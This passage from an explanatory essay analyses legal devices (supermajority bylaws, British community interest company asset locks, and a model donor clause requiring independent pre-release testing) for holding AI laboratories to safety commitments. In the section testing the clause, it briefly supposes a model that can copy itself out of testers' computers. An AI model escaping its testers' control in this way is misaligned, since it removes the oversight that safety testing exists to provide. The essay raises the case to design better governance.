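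The last protection is a clause that no one can amend alone. Local Trust's *Information on asset locks* (2021) notes that people who can make an organization's rules can usually amend them, unless the rules require a large majority. In California, if a board needs a larger vote to change a particular bylaw, it needs the same vote to remove that requirement, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Amending Bylaws of a California Nonprofit Corporation*. If a laboratory needs seven of its nine directors to change its testing policy, three can block the change. But a board that chooses its own members can replace those three when their terms end. Requiring an outsider's approval as well prevents the new board from changing the policy alone, and California law lets a nonprofit put such a requirement in its articles, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5812*.

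### Britain's community interest company

In Britain, a community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that must work for the benefit of a community, which can be the whole population. Its owners can never turn it into an ordinary company. According to the *Community Interest Companies Guidance* (2025), it can stop being a CIC only by dissolving or becoming a charity.

A community interest company can transfer assets only for their full market value, to another body with an asset lock, or for the benefit of the community. If its articles do not name the other body, the Regulator of Community Interest Companies must approve any transfer to that body below market value. Investors can receive dividends, but normally no more than 35% of profits in total. If the company closes, they get back what they paid for their shares plus any unpaid dividends, and the remaining assets go to another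 body with an asset lock.

Suppose investors put £100 million into an AI laboratory that is a CIC, and it makes a £400 million profit. It could pay them up to £140 million and would have to keep the other £260 million for its community purpose. If it later closed with £2 billion after paying its debts, the investors would get their £100 million back and other locked bodies would receive the rest. This is stricter than OpenAI's old profit cap, because it applies at every level of profit and no board can remove it. For the same reason, a laboratory would find it hard to raise billions from investors.

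The asset lock protects the value of the assets more than the mission. A CIC can sell its models to a careless competitor at full price and use the money for something else that benefits the community. It can also borrow against its assets, and creditors come first if it fails. Changing the company's formal purpose requires the Regulator's approval, but the Office of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Information Pack* (2026) describes a "light touch" approach without active supervision of individual companies. Anyone can complain, and the Office's *Complaints about community interest companies* lists a breach of the asset lock among the problems that might lead to a formal investigation. A CIC may also adopt stricter rules than the standard lock, so a laboratory could ban the sale of its models to anyone who does not test them.

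### A model clause for a laboratory

The following outline combines several of these devices. Suppose a donor gives $50 million to a nonprofit laboratory, which agrees to hold the money on trust on these terms:

1. Commitment: before anyone outside the laboratory uses a new model, an independent tester gets full access to it for at least 45 days. The purpose is to find dangerous abilities before release. The laboratory publishes the findings and its response, and any company that receives its models or research must make the same promise.
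2. Report: every six months, the laboratory sends the donor, a named university institute and the attorney general a list of its new models, with the tester and dates for each.
3. Trigger: the donor or the institute can give notice if the laboratory releases an untested model or sends a report more than 30 days late. The laboratory then has 30 days to correct the breach, for example by withdrawing the model until someone has tested it.
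4. Judge: a panel of three, chosen jointly by the donor and the laboratory when they sign, decides within 60 days whether there was a breach and whether the laboratory corrected it. Nobody on the panel may work for an AI developer or own shares in one.
5. Successor: if the breach remains uncorrected, the unspent money goes to a named charity that tests AI models, or to a second charity if the first has closed. For money already spent, the charity receives a matching share of the laboratory's stake in any company it controls.
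6. Amendment: any change needs written approval from the laboratory's board, the institute and the panel. Silence does not count as approval.

The panel deals with the problem that delayed the L.B. Research case. The *Dispute Resolution Stages and Steps chart* notes that disputes end up in court unless the parties choose another binding method. Business Law Today's *Techniques for Addressing and Preventing Disputes before They Arise* recommends that businesses appoint a "standing neutral" at the start of an important relationship, so that someone both sides trust can deal with problems early. The panel's decisions would not bind the attorney general, who has not signed the agreement and could still sue.

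The successor term has to cover money already spent. UCLA's $1 million endowed a professorship, so the money was still there to move, but a laboratory might spend a $50 million gift on computing in a few months. If that gift was a quarter of all the donations the laboratory had received, and the laboratory's stake in a company was later worth $4 billion, the successor would get $1 billion. A court might call that a penalty and refuse to enforce it, because it is 20 times the gift. The donor could reduce the risk by explaining in the agreement why the share is a fair estimate of what the gift paid for.

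### Testing the clause

First, suppose the laboratory reinterprets the commitment by releasing a model without outside testing and calling it an "update" to an earlier one, although it used ten times as much computing power to train it. The panel only has to decide whether the model is new, not whether it is safe. The stated purpose helps, because a model trained with that much more computing power could easily have dangerous abilities that the earlier one lacked. An update that used 20% more would be a closer call, and the laboratory could ask the panel before releasing it.

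The clause would not stop a laboratory from releasing a model after allowing the full 45 days, publishing an alarming report, and replying that it disagreed. The donor could add a ban on releasing any model the tester considers dangerous, but that would give one tester a lot of power, and the laboratory might look for a lenient tester.

Second, suppose the laboratory is in financial distress, with $20 million of the gift left and $80 million owed to creditors. If it holds the gift in trust and has kept it in a separate account, the $20 million should be protected, because a trustee's own creditors normally cannot take trust property. If it owns the money subject only to a condition, the creditors might be paid before anyone proves a breach. The donor should not make insolvency itself the trigger, since American bankruptcy law generally overrides clauses that take property from an owner for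 becoming insolvent.

The wording of the commitment also matters. A laboratory that runs out of money cannot keep a promise to spend $10 million a year on safety, but it can keep a promise not to release untested models by releasing nothing. The case is harder if the laboratory could survive only by releasing a model next week. The institute and the panel could agree to a shorter test, but they should expect the laboratory's board to describe many deadlines as fatal.

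Third, suppose researchers discover that a new type of model can copy itself out of testers' computers, so the commitment to give outsiders full access now increases the danger it was meant to reduce. If the board, the institute and the panel agree, they can amend the clause to require testing inside the laboratory's secure building. If the institute refuses or no longer exists, the laboratory would have to ask a court for permission to deviate from the clause, which could take months.

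A better version would let the panel, on its own, replace the testing method if the laboratory proves that evidence discovered after the gift shows the old method increases the risk, and that the new method would serve the same purpose. The laboratory should hold back the model while the panel decides. Otherwise it could release the model first and look for the supporting evidence afterward.

### Precise terms and broad missions

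A precise term is easier to enforce than a broad mission, but it is more likely to become useless or harmful as circumstances change. A broad mission can adapt to almost anything, so a board can defend almost any decision under it. UCLA could not fill a heart surgery professorship within a few years of agreeing to its terms, and the trade-off is greater for AI because testing methods may change completely in that time.

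A laboratory can combine a broad purpose with precise commitments by putting them in different documents. Its certificate of incorporation can state the broad purpose, such as developing AI safely for the public's benefit, which applies to all its charitable assets and needs an outsider's approval to change. Gift agreements can contain the precise commitments, each with its own purpose and expiry date. After three years, for example, the laboratory and the institute would have to agree on new terms, and the old ones would continue until they did. This gives the laboratory a reason to negotiate and requires the institute to consider whether its preferred test still works.

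Donors can also avoid depending too heavily on any clause by paying in installments. A donor who promises $10 million a year for five years, on condition that the laboratory keeps its testing commitment, can stop paying after a breach without having to recover money or first prove the breach in court. This protects only the money the donor still has, and it helps little once a laboratory has found investors, as OpenAI did after Musk stopped his quarterly payments.
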